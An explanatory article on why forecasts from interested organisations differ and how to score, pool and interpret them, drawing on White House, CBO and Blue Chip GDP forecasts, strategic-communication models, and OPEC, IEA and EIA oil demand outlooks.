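# Reconciling forecasts from organisations with different incentives

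## Why organisations' forecasts differ, and how forecasts are scored and combined

A forecast is an estimate of a quantity, or of the probability of an event, made before anyone can observe the outcome. Governments, companies, international agencies and research groups publish forecasts of economic growth, oil demand, industrial accidents and, more recently, the abilities of artificial intelligence. Two organisations often publish very different forecasts of the same thing. Reconciling them means working out why they differ and what a reader should believe after seeing both. This is hardest when one of the organisations benefits from a high or low number.

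Forecasts of American economic growth in 2026 are a simple example. In the budget it released in April of that year, the White House (2026) forecast that real GDP (economic output adjusted for inflation) would grow 3.5% over the four quarters of 2026. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a non-partisan agency that prepares budget estimates for Congress, expected 2.2%. The average forecast in the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters was 1.8%. Gaps of this size matter to a budget. The White House estimated that growth one percentage point lower in every year to 2036 would add about $4.3 trillion to federal deficits.

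### Five sources of disagreement

Several things could lie behind such a gap, and more than one can operate at once.

1. The organisations answer different questions, or start from different baselines. CBO has to assume that current law stays as it is, while the White House assumes that the President's proposals take effect.
2. They have different information. The Blue Chip survey dates from early October 2025, the White House's figures from early November.
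3. They use different models. CBO credits AI with only about a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year, according to Newsmax's *CBO Forecasts Higher Deficits Under Trump* (2026), at a time when administration officials were pointing to investment in factories and AI data centres as a reason for much faster growth.
4. Errors in one direction cost them more than errors in the other, a situation that economists call asymmetric loss. A grid operator that forecasts too little demand risks blackouts, and one that forecasts too much merely pays for spare capacity, so a cautious operator leans high.
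5. They have an interest in what people believe. With growth of 3% a year the President's budget shows federal debt falling to 94% of GDP by 2036, a result that CRFB's *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget* traces largely to the growth assumption; CBO projects 120%.

The White House attributes the difference between its forecast and the others to its policy assumption and to the dates. The dates explain little, because CBO's February outlook included economic developments up to 3 December 2025 (CBO, 2026), about a month more than the White House had, and its figure for 2026 was still 2.2%. The policy assumption may explain more, but measuring its effect requires an estimate of how much deregulation and the other proposals would raise growth, and the White House has an interest in that estimate too. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the different baseline from the effect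 of the White House's interest.

The GDP figures reported so far don't settle much either. In August, Chinn (2026), in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*, found that reported GDP was tracking the mean forecast in the Wall Street Journal's April survey. But that survey came five months after the White House fixed its numbers, so its forecasters had later data to work from, and a single year cannot show whether a forecaster was biased or unlucky.

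### What an organisation believes and what it publishes

Two organisations can believe the same thing and publish different numbers. Bickel, Floehr and Kim point out in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, artificially avoids publishing a 50% chance of rain. The evidence must sometimes favour 50%, and on those days the broadcaster publishes a different number.

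Evidence and argument can shrink a difference in belief. If CBO and the White House disagree about what AI does to productivity, each can show the other its data. Data will help much less if the forecaster already knows that the published number is off. The two situations look alike from outside, because an official who picks the most hopeful of several defensible models may sincerely believe it. The term incentive bias therefore means a systematic error in published forecasts that favours the forecaster's interests, whether deliberate or not.

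Some published numbers are scenarios rather than forecasts. A scenario works out what would follow if certain policies held, whether or not its publisher expects them to. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes several scenarios each year and says that none of them is a forecast (IEA, 2025). In its 2025 outlook, fossil-fuel use peaks before 2030 if governments carry out their stated policies, but oil and gas demand keeps rising for decades if they abandon their plans, according to Carbon Brief's news article *IEA*. The IEA produced both projections with the same model.

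CBO's baseline is between a scenario and a prediction. CBO (2025) calls it a current-law forecast and gives the example of the deduction for state and local taxes, which the law caps at $40,000 in 2025 and at $10,000 after 2029. CBO must include that drop in its forecast even if its analysts expect Congress to prevent it. If Congress keeps the higher cap, CBO's deficit forecast will be wrong, but the error will show little about CBO's judgement.

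Anyone comparing forecasts must therefore first harmonise them, which means converting them to the same definitions, units, baseline and scenario. Even the White House's table comparing its forecasts with others needs some of this work. The table's Blue Chip growth rates switch from fourth-quarter comparisons to year-over-year ones after 2026, and its Federal Reserve inflation figures use a different price index.

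### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only after resolution, when the question is settled by a stated rule once the outcome is known. The Bureau of Economic Analysis revises its GDP estimates, for example, so the rule for a question about growth in 2026 has to specify which release counts. Scoring theory is simplest for a probability forecast, which states how likely an event is as a number from 0 to 1.

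A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. When the forecast was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is reasonable, but when it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

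Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, ran the same check on about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations. Near-term probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% or above 90% were not. Overall, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, especially in the warm months. Asymmetric loss would produce this bias, since viewers complain more about getting soaked than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, but calibration figures alone cannot establish the reason.

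Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated and tells nobody when to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, accordingly separate calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, and describe the aim as the greatest sharpness compatible with calibration. A score puts both into one number. The Brier score over n questions is

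Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together and so ran from 0 to 2.) In his worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095 on the scale used here, while a flat 30% on every occasion would have scored 0.21.

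The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of p scores ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is never above zero, and higher is better. It differs from the Brier score mostly for probabilities near 0 or 1. If one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would have a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, treat the choice of score as a value judgement about how different such probabilities are. Someone planning against a rare disaster would care that 1% is ten times 0.1%.

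No score ranks forecasters fairly unless they answered the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery note that rain is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others. A forecaster who is given easy questions will look skilful.

Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report exactly what they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of

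q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a meteorologist p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not. A meteorologist who thinks rain is 70% likely expects 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%, so she reports 100%. Brier had similar conduct in mind when he complained of forecasters "playing the system".

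The guarantee of honesty holds only for a forecaster who cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain exceeds some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the threshold is 40% and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 35%, reporting 41% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.06², or 0.0036, by the formula above. Even if the mayor docks the forecaster's pay by $1,000 for each full point of Brier score, the lie costs her an expected $3.60, so she gains by lying if she gets a kickback larger than that. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distortion, small distortions carry little penalty, yet they can change the mayor's decision when the forecaster's true belief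 is near the threshold.

Boutilier shows that a decision maker can get honest forecasts by adding a payment that offsets the forecaster's stake in the decision, provided the decision maker knows what that stake is. In practice, nobody pays a finance ministry or an oil exporter according to its Brier score, so readers of their forecasts have to allow for strategic reporting.

### Combining probabilities

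A reader with several forecasts, and no strong reason to discard any of them, can combine them. Take forecasts p₁ to pₘ and weights w₁ to wₘ that add up to 1. The weights may be equal, or may depend on how well each forecaster did on test questions with known answers. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

The logarithmic pool works with odds, p/(1 − p), and averages their logarithms:

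ln[p/(1 − p)] = w₁ ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + … + wₘ ln[pₘ/(1 − pₘ)]

This is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and turning the result back into a probability.

If one organisation puts the chance of an event at 10%, another puts it at 60%, and the reader trusts them equally, the linear pool is 35%. For the logarithmic pool, the odds are 1/9 and 3/2. Their product is 1/6, and its square root is about 0.408, which corresponds to a probability of 0.408/1.408, or about 29%. This is nearer the lower forecast because 10% is much further from even odds than 60% is.

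The linear pool makes sense when the reader thinks one forecaster has the right model but cannot tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is half of 10% plus half of 60%, or 35%.

The logarithmic pool suits forecasters who start from the same prior probability and then learn different things. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence, so when forecasters share a prior, averaging their log-odds averages the strength of their evidence. Neyman illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed and another under the second, and each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. The linear pool gives the third bed about 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%,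 which is far closer to what someone who had looked under both beds would think.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each pool also has a formal defect that the other lacks. With the linear pool, the result depends on whether new data arrive before or after pooling. With the logarithmic pool, this order does not matter, but adding the pooled probabilities of two exclusive events gives a different answer from pooling the probability that either happens, and no formula avoids both problems.

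Neyman and Roughgarden choose the pooling method according to how forecasts are scored. The linear pool guarantees the largest improvement over picking a forecaster at random under the Brier score, and the logarithmic pool does so under the logarithmic score. Neyman says the logarithmic pool has typically done better on real data, although the plain average often beats more elaborate methods.

The logarithmic pool has a weakness when a forecaster has a stake in the result, a case that none of these arguments covers. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the logarithmic pool of 0.1% and 50% as roughly 3%, where a plain average would be 25%. The lower figure is sensible if solid evidence supports the 0.1%. But if the first of the two organisations at 10% and 60% shaded its forecast down to 1%, the linear pool would drop from 35% to 30.5%, and the logarithmic pool from 29%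 to 11%. An interested party that knows how the reader combines forecasts can therefore distort the result much more when the reader uses the logarithmic pool.

Both pools can also give a probability too close to the prior. For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see one toss land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Either pool returns 2/3, which is correct if they watched the same toss. If they watched different tosses, they have seen two heads between them and the correct probability is 3/4. Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further from the prior.

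### What averaging removes

For forecasts of a quantity, such as GDP growth, the case for averaging rests on how errors behave. Call the forecast minus the outcome the error. The bias is the average error over many forecasts, the variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average, and

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

If m forecasters share the same bias b and their errors otherwise vary independently, each with variance v, the mean squared error of their average forecast is b² + v/m. Adding forecasters shrinks v/m toward zero but leaves b² unchanged.

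The White House publishes its record since 2002 in forecasting average growth over two years, alongside the records of CBO and the Blue Chip panel. The mean errors and root mean squared errors below are the White House's figures, in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from them and are approximate because of rounding.

| Forecaster | Mean error (bias) | Root mean squared error | Bias² | Variance |
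|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| CBO | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Blue Chip | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Successive administrations' errors varied about as much as the private panel's, but their forecasts were worse because they were more biased. The White House attributes this bias partly to assuming that its proposals would become law. CBO and the private panel had no presidential programme to defend, yet they were also too optimistic, by 0.4 points. Some of the administrations' optimism is therefore probably ordinary error that all the forecasters made, leaving about 0.6 points for the policy assumption and the administrations' interest in defending their programmes combined.

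An equal average of the three would have had a bias of 0.6, because all three erred in the same direction. If the scatter in their errors was independent, the average's root mean squared error would have been about 0.9, better than any of the three. If the scatter moved together, it would have been about 1.2, slightly worse than CBO alone. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because an unforeseen recession throws every forecaster off in the same direction.

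The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same effect in terms of bracketing. Two forecasts bracket the outcome when one is too high and the other too low. The 3.5% and 2.2% forecasts for 2026 average 2.85%. If growth were 2.8%, the two forecasts would be off by 0.7 and 0.6 points and their average by only 0.05. If growth were 1.5%, both would be too high, by 2.0 and 0.7 points, and their average would be off by 1.35, exactly the mean of the two errors. The average's error is never larger than the mean of the individual errors, and it is smaller only when forecasts bracket the outcome.

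Forecasters who read the same data make the same mistakes, and *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) notes that the bias from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows. A shared interest has the same effect. Ten firms that sell the same product may agree closely on how fast its market will grow, and adding an eleventh would only make the consensus look firmer. A forecaster with the opposite interest could pull the average back toward the truth, but the two biases cancel only if they are about the same size.

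## What can be learned from a forecaster who has a stake in the answer

The simplest way to correct for a forecaster who gains from a high number is to subtract something from the forecast, but this works only until the forecaster expects it. A forecaster who wants readers to end up 0.1 above the truth, and knows they will subtract 0.1, can add 0.2. Readers who expect this will subtract 0.2, and so on without end. Economists call this cheap talk. The forecaster faces no direct penalty for the statement, nobody can check it in time, and it matters only through what readers do with it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through.

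### One forecaster with a stake

In their model a sender knows the value of some quantity and a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, the receiver then acts on it, and each knows what the other wants. An equilibrium is a way of sending messages and a way of interpreting them such that neither side gains by changing its own part. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired. The theorem stands.)

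Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an estimate as close to the truth as possible, the sender wants one that is too high by b, and each loses the square of the distance from what they want. Suppose also that the sender says "low" when the truth is below some cut-off a and "high" when it is above. A receiver who hears "low" estimates a/2, the middle of the lower interval, and one who hears "high" estimates (1 + a)/2. When the truth is exactly a, the sender must find the two messages equally good, or senders just to one side of the cut-off would switch. The estimate this sender wants, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two on offer:

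a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the receiver estimates 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". A sender who knows that the truth is 0.2 would like the receiver to believe 0.3. Saying "low" is credible because it leaves the estimate only 0.15 below what the sender wants, while falsely saying "high" would put it 0.35 above.

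The same condition limits the number of messages. Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. For b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so at most two fit. Once b reaches 0.25, the lower of the two intervals has zero length and the receiver learns nothing. With b = 0.01, up to seven intervals fit.

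A receiver with no message would estimate 0.5 and have a mean squared error of 0.083. Two messages reduce the error to 0.031. If the receiver could bind herself to accept whatever number the sender named, the error would fall to just under 0.01, because the sender would name a number only 0.1 too high. She cannot normally make that promise, because on hearing the number she would want to correct it. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) reviews models in which letting the expert decide, with a commitment not to overrule the decision, works better than asking for advice.

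How much a reader can learn from a real forecast depends on the size of the forecaster's stake relative to the range of values the reader thinks possible. If growth could plausibly be anywhere within a band of four percentage points, b = 0.1 corresponds to a wish to mislead by 0.4 points. If good public data narrow the band to 1.6 points, the same wish corresponds to b = 0.25 and the forecast becomes worthless. An interested party's forecast therefore adds least when readers already know a lot. The intervals are also shorter at the end the forecaster dislikes, so a forecast against the forecaster's interest narrows down the truth more than one in its favour. The decimals in a published figure may carry no information, even when the figure as a whole does.

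There is also always an equilibrium in which the sender conveys no information, however small their stake. Valsecchi explains that a receiver who expects only noise ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to send anything informative.

### A second forecaster with a different stake

How much a second interested party adds depends on whether anyone can check what the parties say. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies the case where claims can be checked, so a party can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose a company's product test gave a result between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the company wants readers to think the result was high. It can publish the result, which an auditor could confirm, or say nothing. If readers assumed that silent companies had average results, at 0.5, every company above 0.5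 would publish. Readers would then put the silent ones at 0.25, companies above 0.25 would publish too, and so on until silence implied a result of zero. A sufficiently sceptical reader can therefore learn everything from one interested party, and Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary.

But the reader has to know that the test took place. If there is an even chance that the company never ran one, its silence may only mean that it has no result to report, and the company does best to hide any result below about 0.41. A rival that had the same results and wanted the company to look bad would publish exactly what the company hides. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the general condition from Milgrom and Roberts, which is that all the information is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Two companies selling the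 same product would not meet this condition, because both would hide the bad results.

Readers have to wait for the outcome to check a forecast, but they can check the data, contracts and model code behind it as soon as the forecaster releases them. Organisations with opposing interests are therefore much more useful to a reader when they publish their inputs.

Adding a sender with the opposite bias can help even when nobody can check the reports. In the example with b = 0.1, suppose a second sender also knows the truth but wants the estimate to be 0.1 too low. Both report at once, and each can say only "high" or "low". In one equilibrium, the sender who favours high estimates says "low" only if the truth is below 0.2, and the sender who favours low ones says "high" only if it is above 0.8. Most of the time each sender reports in the direction of its bias, and the receiver learns only that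 the truth is between 0.2 and 0.8. When they agree, one of them has reported against its bias, and the receiver can place the truth within an interval of length 0.2. The mean squared error falls from 0.031 with one sender to 0.019 with two.

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) have a decision maker consult two experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. A single exchange never reveals the whole truth, but a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal may. The advantage of opposite biases depends on the set-up. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, where the decision maker delegates, a second expert can help even when equally or more biased than the first, and equal biases are better than opposite ones.

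*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) gives a stronger result for decisions that depend on more than one quantity. Suppose a legislature wants to know how many jobs a clean-air law would eliminate and how much illness it would prevent. Carmakers want it to overestimate the job losses, but have no reason to distort the health figure taken by itself. Environmental groups want it to overestimate the health benefit, but have no reason to distort the job figure. The legislature should then take the health figure from the carmakers and the job figure from the environmental groups. More generally, each expert wants to pull the outcome away from the legislature's ideal in some direction, but shares the legislature's preferences along the line at right angles to that pull. If two experts pull in directions that are neither the same nor opposite, the two lines together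 cover both quantities, and the legislature can learn both however large the conflict of interest.

Battaglini (1999), in a draft with the same title, uses the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives to illustrate the problem. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence on health and nearly ignored the economy, while opponents argued almost entirely about jobs. Each side volunteered evidence on the subject it cared about most, which is almost the reverse of what Battaglini's result requires. To use that result, a reader has to ask each side about the other subject and hope that it knows the answer. A reader with only one source can expect to learn less, but a utility that wants regulators to expect high electricity demand may still be a good guide to the month in which demand will peak.

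### Whether real organisations fit the models

The models assume that the reader knows which way each party leans and by how much. Readers can often tell the direction but seldom the size. Even the White House's long record on growth shows only the combined effect of its interest and its policy assumption. When readers cannot tell who is biased, consulting more experts may leave them worse off. Thordal-Le Quement describes this effect in a market where some experts are honest and others always want the reader to take a higher action. The biased experts imitate the honest ones to discourage the reader from asking anyone else.

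Experts in most of these models also know the truth exactly, unlike real forecasters. Valsecchi reports that Battaglini later showed, in 2004, that full revelation is impossible when experts observe the truth with independent errors, however many experts or quantities there are. The reader wants to average many noisy reports, which requires detailed ones, but detail gives each expert more room to distort.

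Organisations with a stake in a forecast are not always opponents. CBO has no programme opposed to the President's, and firms in the same industry mostly share a stake. A finance ministry may want lenders to expect fast growth and its own spending departments to expect slow growth, and then an outsider cannot tell which way its published number is biased. The part of the theory that applies best to organisations is the value of concessions. Similar numbers from two organisations with opposed stakes are better evidence than similar numbers from allies. When the opponents' numbers are far apart, the theory gives no reason to place the truth at the midpoint.

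### Wanting to look good

Many forecasters care about their careers but not about what anyone decides using their forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, modelled two versions of this concern. In both, everyone shares a public expectation and each forecaster also has some private evidence. The honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted by their precision. If the public expectation for growth is 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally precise, the honest forecast is 3%.

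A forecaster who wants clients to think she is well informed has a reason to move her forecast towards what everyone already expects. For example, her evidence might point to growth of 4% when the general expectation is 2%. If she gives the two equal weight, she expects 3%. Clients who assume she is honest would infer from a forecast of 3% that her evidence pointed to 4%, and they will later judge her by how far that evidence was from the outcome. Since she expects the outcome to be 3%, she wants them to think her evidence pointed to 3%, so she publishes a forecast of 2.5%.

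Shading her forecasts benefits her only while clients take them at face value. If they understand her motive, they will reinterpret 2.5%, and the shading gains her nothing. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts in equilibrium do not lean towards the public expectation but are coarse, so her wish to be thought a good forecaster makes them less informative. In the simplest case she reports only whether her evidence is above or below 2%. If the uncertainty around the public expectation has a standard deviation of one point, her two possible forecasts amount to about 2.6% and 1.4%.

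Contests, by contrast, push forecasts away from the public expectation, which is 2% in this example. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards honesty when the forecaster's pay depends on the score itself, but newspapers tend to celebrate whoever came first. With many entrants and a prize for the closest, the honest forecast of 3% has the best chance of being exactly right. Moving slightly further from 2% barely reduces that chance, and it leaves fewer rivals to share the prize with, because they cluster around the public expectation. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, the weight on private evidence rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, and the forecaster publishes 3.24%.

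A reader who knows the rules can undo this exaggeration, since each published number still corresponds to one value of the private evidence. A forecast of 3.24% implies evidence of 4% and therefore an honest forecast of 3%. The coarse forecasts of the reputation model cannot be corrected this way, because they omit the detail needed to recover the evidence.

The evidence that Ottaviani and Sørensen review suggests that forecasters exaggerate how far their views differ from the public expectation. Most studies find that forecasts above that expectation tend to turn out too high, and studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts that allow for shared errors find the same. Contests may not be the cause, because forecasters who know their own ability may exaggerate to display it, since better-informed people's forecasts vary more. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*,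 Mitchell and Pearce found signs that independent members of the Wall Street Journal's panel make more radical predictions than members employed by financial institutions. This could be because independents gain more from publicity and employees have more to lose from an embarrassing miss, but the data do not establish the cause.

### Honest numbers that lean one way

A forecaster may publish a biased number without wishing to mislead or impress anyone. Suppose a grid operator believes that peak demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 100 gigawatts, and that each gigawatt of shortage costs four times as much as each gigawatt of spare capacity. Planning for the average, 90, has an expected cost of 12.5 (counting a spare gigawatt as 1). The cheapest plan is 96, the level that demand has a one in five chance of exceeding, and its expected cost is 8. If the operator publishes 96 as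 its forecast, the forecast will be too high by 6 gigawatts on average, even though the operator's beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Under asymmetric loss like this, the bias grows with the uncertainty, so if better data narrow the range to between 88 and 92, the best plan is 91.2 and the bias drops to 1.2.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked whether this could explain the bias of professional economists. They took 108 forecasters of American output growth, before adjustment for inflation, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts. Ninety of them forecast too low on average, and the mean shortfall was 0.6 points at an annual rate. To measure asymmetry they used the loss function

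loss = α × error² if the forecast was too low, and (1 − α) × error² if it was too high,

where α = 0.5 means that both kinds of error cost the same. Standard regression tests, which assume that they do, rejected rational forecasting for 29 of the 108 at the 5% level. When Elliott and colleagues estimated α for each forecaster instead, the share of rejections fell to roughly the 5% that chance alone would produce. Most values of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, an overestimate costs one and a half times as much as an equal underestimate, which is hardly an extreme preference.

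Their result shows that asymmetric loss could account for the bias, but it is weaker evidence that it does, because tests on such short records have little power to detect forecasters who simply use information badly. In a smaller survey that gives affiliations, the estimates for six academics were closer to 0.5 than those for 12 industry and 15 bank economists, as one would expect if academics lose less from a wrong forecast, although Elliott and colleagues call the sample too small to be conclusive. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found that the degree and even the direction of the asymmetry changed over time, both in that survey and in the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff. A reader therefore cannot safely apply last decade's correction to this year's forecast, and an explanation that allows the preference to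 change direction can fit almost any bias.

### What persistent disagreement implies

Finally, suppose two forecasters are honest and know each other's numbers. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, both update by Bayes' rule, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows this, and so on without limit.

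Surprisingly, they need not show each other any evidence. Two people might each watch a different toss of the earlier coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they hear each other's numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If both had seen heads, they would agree from the start but still raise their estimates on hearing each other, so honest people who already agree may have something to learn from talking.

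When two people go on disagreeing openly, at least one assumption must therefore fail. They may have started from different priors, one of them may be reasoning badly, or they may not believe each other's numbers are sincere. Different priors are common in practice. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that forecasters read the same public data differently, and economists in the industry attribute this to their models. Organisations with stakes can be expected to doubt each other's sincerity, and a published number may not be anyone's actual probability. The White House and CBO can differ every year without either being irrational. Lasting disagreement also does not prove that someone has a stake, since superforecasters and AI specialists stayed far apart on existential risk from AI after long discussion.

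### The pattern each mechanism leaves

With enough forecasts and outcomes, a reader can look for the patterns that the mechanisms predict.

| Mechanism | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk with wary readers | Forecasts fall into a few broad bands, and differences within a band do not predict outcomes |
| Cheap talk with trusting readers | A steady lean towards the forecaster's interest, which changes when the interest changes |
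| Withholding provable facts | Favourable data appear and other data do not; rivals publish what is missing |
| Reputation with trusting readers | Forecasts stay too close to the public expectation, so those above it turn out too low |
| Reputation with wary readers | A few coarse positions, and errors that the forecasts do not predict |
| Contests | Forecasts above the public expectation turn out too high and those below it too low |
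| Asymmetric loss | A steady lean away from the costlier error, larger when uncertainty is greater |
| Different priors or models | Gaps that persist after the forecasters exchange all their data, and that do not follow anyone's stake |

Trusting readers, asymmetric loss and plain error can each produce a consistent bias, so the bias alone does not identify its cause. Comparing periods helps to separate them. If an analyst's forecasts for a company turn pessimistic soon after her bank sells its shares, with no news to account for it, the stake is the more likely cause. If the bias grows in volatile years while the stake stays the same, asymmetric loss is a better explanation. Forecasters with no stake provide another check, as CBO and the Blue Chip panel did for the White House's growth forecasts.

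## Oil demand: the IEA, OPEC and the US Energy Information Administration

The IEA, OPEC and the US Energy Information Administration publish closely watched monthly forecasts of world oil demand. Satoh and Moore (2025) reported in November 2025 that the three organisations' forecasts for 2026 were as much as 1.8 million barrels a day (mb/d) apart. This gap was the widest since 2002 and about equal to France's oil consumption. A year later it had reached 3.4 mb/d.

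### Who the forecasters are

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a group of governments that sell oil, so it has obvious reasons to prefer a high forecast. Expectations of strong demand encourage investment in oil, and OPEC thinks the industry needs $17.7 trillion by 2050, according to S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026). They also give importers less reason to switch to alternatives. But OPEC's forecasts also matter for its own production. According to The National's *Why the IEA and Opec are split on what comes next* (2026), OPEC expected demand for crude from its wider alliance, OPEC+, to grow in 2026, which would have let the group resume production increases. If members pump more to meet demand that never comes, the price falls, so exaggeration is riskier for OPEC in a forecast for next year than in one for 2050.

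Oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and its member governments still fund it. Importers could want either a low forecast, which supports policies to replace oil, or a high one, which encourages drilling and so keeps oil cheap. Recent political pressure has been for higher forecasts. The United States is the IEA's largest contributor, and its energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the agency's projections of a peak in demand "nonsensical", according to Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030*.

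The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency of Wright's department. Its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) notes that, by law, no other official has to approve the agency's forecasts. An administration that wants more drilling would presumably like the EIA to forecast high demand, yet in July 2026 its forecast was the lowest of the three.

### Splitting a gap into baseline and growth

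The International Energy Forum (IEF) in Riyadh compares the three outlooks every month. In July, the IEF (2026) reported that OPEC expected demand of 105.9 million barrels a day (mb/d) in 2026, the IEA 103.5 and the EIA 102.8. By then the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil, had been disrupted. The war may explain only part of the 3.1 mb/d gap between OPEC and the EIA.

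A forecast for 2026 is an estimate for 2025 plus expected growth, so the gap between two forecasts has two parts:

gap in 2026 = difference in 2025 estimates + difference in growth.

OPEC put 2025 demand at 105.2 million barrels a day and the EIA put it at 104.0, a difference of 1.2. For 2026, OPEC expected growth of 0.8 and the EIA expected a fall of 1.2, a difference of 2.0. (The two differences add up to 3.2, which doesn't exactly match the total gap because of rounding.) More than a third of the gap between their 2026 forecasts therefore came from their different estimates for 2025, which had already ended.

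All three bodies put 2025 demand in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 45.9 mb/d. They differed only over the rest of the world, where official statistics are less complete and forecasters must estimate more themselves. OPEC and the EIA were already about 1.2 mb/d apart on demand in 2023, according to EnergyNow (2026).

The July forecasts for 2027 nearly agreed on growth, at 1.9 to 2.0 mb/d, but their demand levels were 3.1 mb/d apart. By November, the growth forecasts had diverged too. The table uses OPEC's figures from allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the IEA's from WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) and the EIA's from the November edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The 2025 figures for OPEC and the IEA are the 2026 level minus that year's growth.

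| mb/d, November 2026 | 2025 | Growth in 2026 | 2026 | Growth in 2027 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | 105.5 | +0.2 | 105.7 | +2.6 | 108.3 |
| IEA | 105.0 | −2.7 | 102.3 | +2.0 | 104.3 |
| EIA | 104.4 | −2.0 | 102.4 | +2.0 | 104.4 |

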